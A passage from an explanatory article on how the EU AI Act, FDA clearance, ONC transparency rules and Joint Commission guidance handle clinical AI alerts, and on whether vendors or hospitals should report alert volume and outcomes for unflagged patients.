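The Act goes further than US law on human oversight. A high-risk system's design must let the people overseeing it understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Hospitals must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A charge nurse who could not decline to evaluate an alert, like the bedside staff Mitchell described at Kaiser Permanente, would have trouble meeting that standard. Being aware of automation bias offers only weak protection against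 it, since wrong advice misled even the trained physicians in Qazi's experiment.

The Act also requires vendors to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life. Hospitals must monitor the system's operation and keep its automatic logs for at least six months, which would be enough to count alerts. If a system keeps learning after launch, its developer must reduce the risk that biased outputs will feed back into its inputs. This provision covers the retraining loop, but not a fixed model whose alerts change what staff chart.

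The Act as adopted applied these duties to listed uses such as triage from 2 August 2026, and to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, at the latest. The duties for medical-device software do not yet apply under either timetable. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are largely exempt until their design changes significantly, so older alerts could remain exempt for years.

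### What nobody has to measure

The table compares the rules with four things a hospital would need to know.

| | Alert volume | Local positive predictive value | Capacity to respond | Outcomes of unflagged patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA clearance of Bayesian's device | Counted in the test | Measured at four test hospitals, then monitored by the company | No | Missed cases counted, outcomes not reported |
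| ONC transparency rule, until 28 December | No | Vendor discloses its own results | No | No |
| Joint Commission guidance | Voluntary | Voluntary | No | No |
| EU AI Act | Logs make a count possible | Vendor and hospital monitor performance in general terms | Overseers must have "necessary support" | Only a forecast, for some hospitals |

Of these rules, the forecast in the last cell comes closest to addressing crowding out. Before using a system on the Act's high-risk list, public bodies and private providers of public services must assess which groups of people it is likely to affect and how it might harm them. A careful assessment of a triage tool would include the patients it moves down the queue. But the duty doesn't extend to systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices, so a public hospital would have to assess an emergency triage tool but not a sepsis alert on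 its wards. Even when an assessment is required, nobody has to count deaths among unflagged patients after the system is in use.

The requirements understandably omit staff capacity, because regulators approve products and the number of nurses on a night shift isn't a property of a product. But the New York simulation suggests that a device could meet every accuracy standard and still lose much of its benefit because its threshold doesn't fit the staff available.

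### Vendors or hospitals

ONC argues for withdrawing the AI disclosures because clinicians rarely opened them while caring for patients, the burden discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the discrimination rule. The first point is probably true, but it is not a strong reason for removal. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of public comments opposed the removal, and that some pointed out that the real readers are the committees that buy and supervise the software. Relying on the FDA leaves a gap because many decision-support tools never go through its review. The government's estimate of $1.55 billion in savings covers the whole rule, so it doesn't show how much the AI disclosures cost.

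There are better reasons for leaving much of the work to hospitals. The right threshold differs from one hospital to another, as the test of Epic's second model showed. Only the hospital knows how many patients its response nurses can see, and only it can find out whether answering an alert delayed another patient's pain relief. A national limit on false alerts would also be a mistake, because a limit that suits a hospital with one rapid response nurse might force another with spare staff to miss patients it could have helped.

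But a small hospital may have no analyst to test an alerting model. Without a vendor's figures, hundreds of hospitals would each have to repeat the same test, most of them with too few cases to learn much. A vendor could pool patients from all its customers, including those from groups too small to audit at any one hospital. But others need to be able to check vendors' figures, because vendors benefit from good results, and Michigan's results for Epic's first model were well below the company's own.

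Nonalgorithmic describes records, released after a lawsuit, from a different Medicare programme, a pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments. In Texas, the software approved 62% of requests. Clinicians reviewed the rest and approved more than half of them, which raised the total to 84%. Outside checking could not have found this if the government hadn't kept the records.

It makes sense to divide reporting by who holds the data. Vendors could report, for several thresholds, how many alerts a product sends per 1,000 patients and how many cases it catches before doctors act, with separate results for groups that are small at any one hospital. Hospitals could report how often staff reach flagged patients in time and what happens to everyone else. Accreditors are better placed than the FDA to ask for the hospital reports because they already inspect how hospitals work.

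For now, US hospitals can put such terms in their contracts, and Nonalgorithmic advises them to require the 31 facts in the contract and again with every update. A large health system can probably insist on this, but a rural hospital that takes its vendor's standard contract probably can't, and it is also the least able to do the testing itself.
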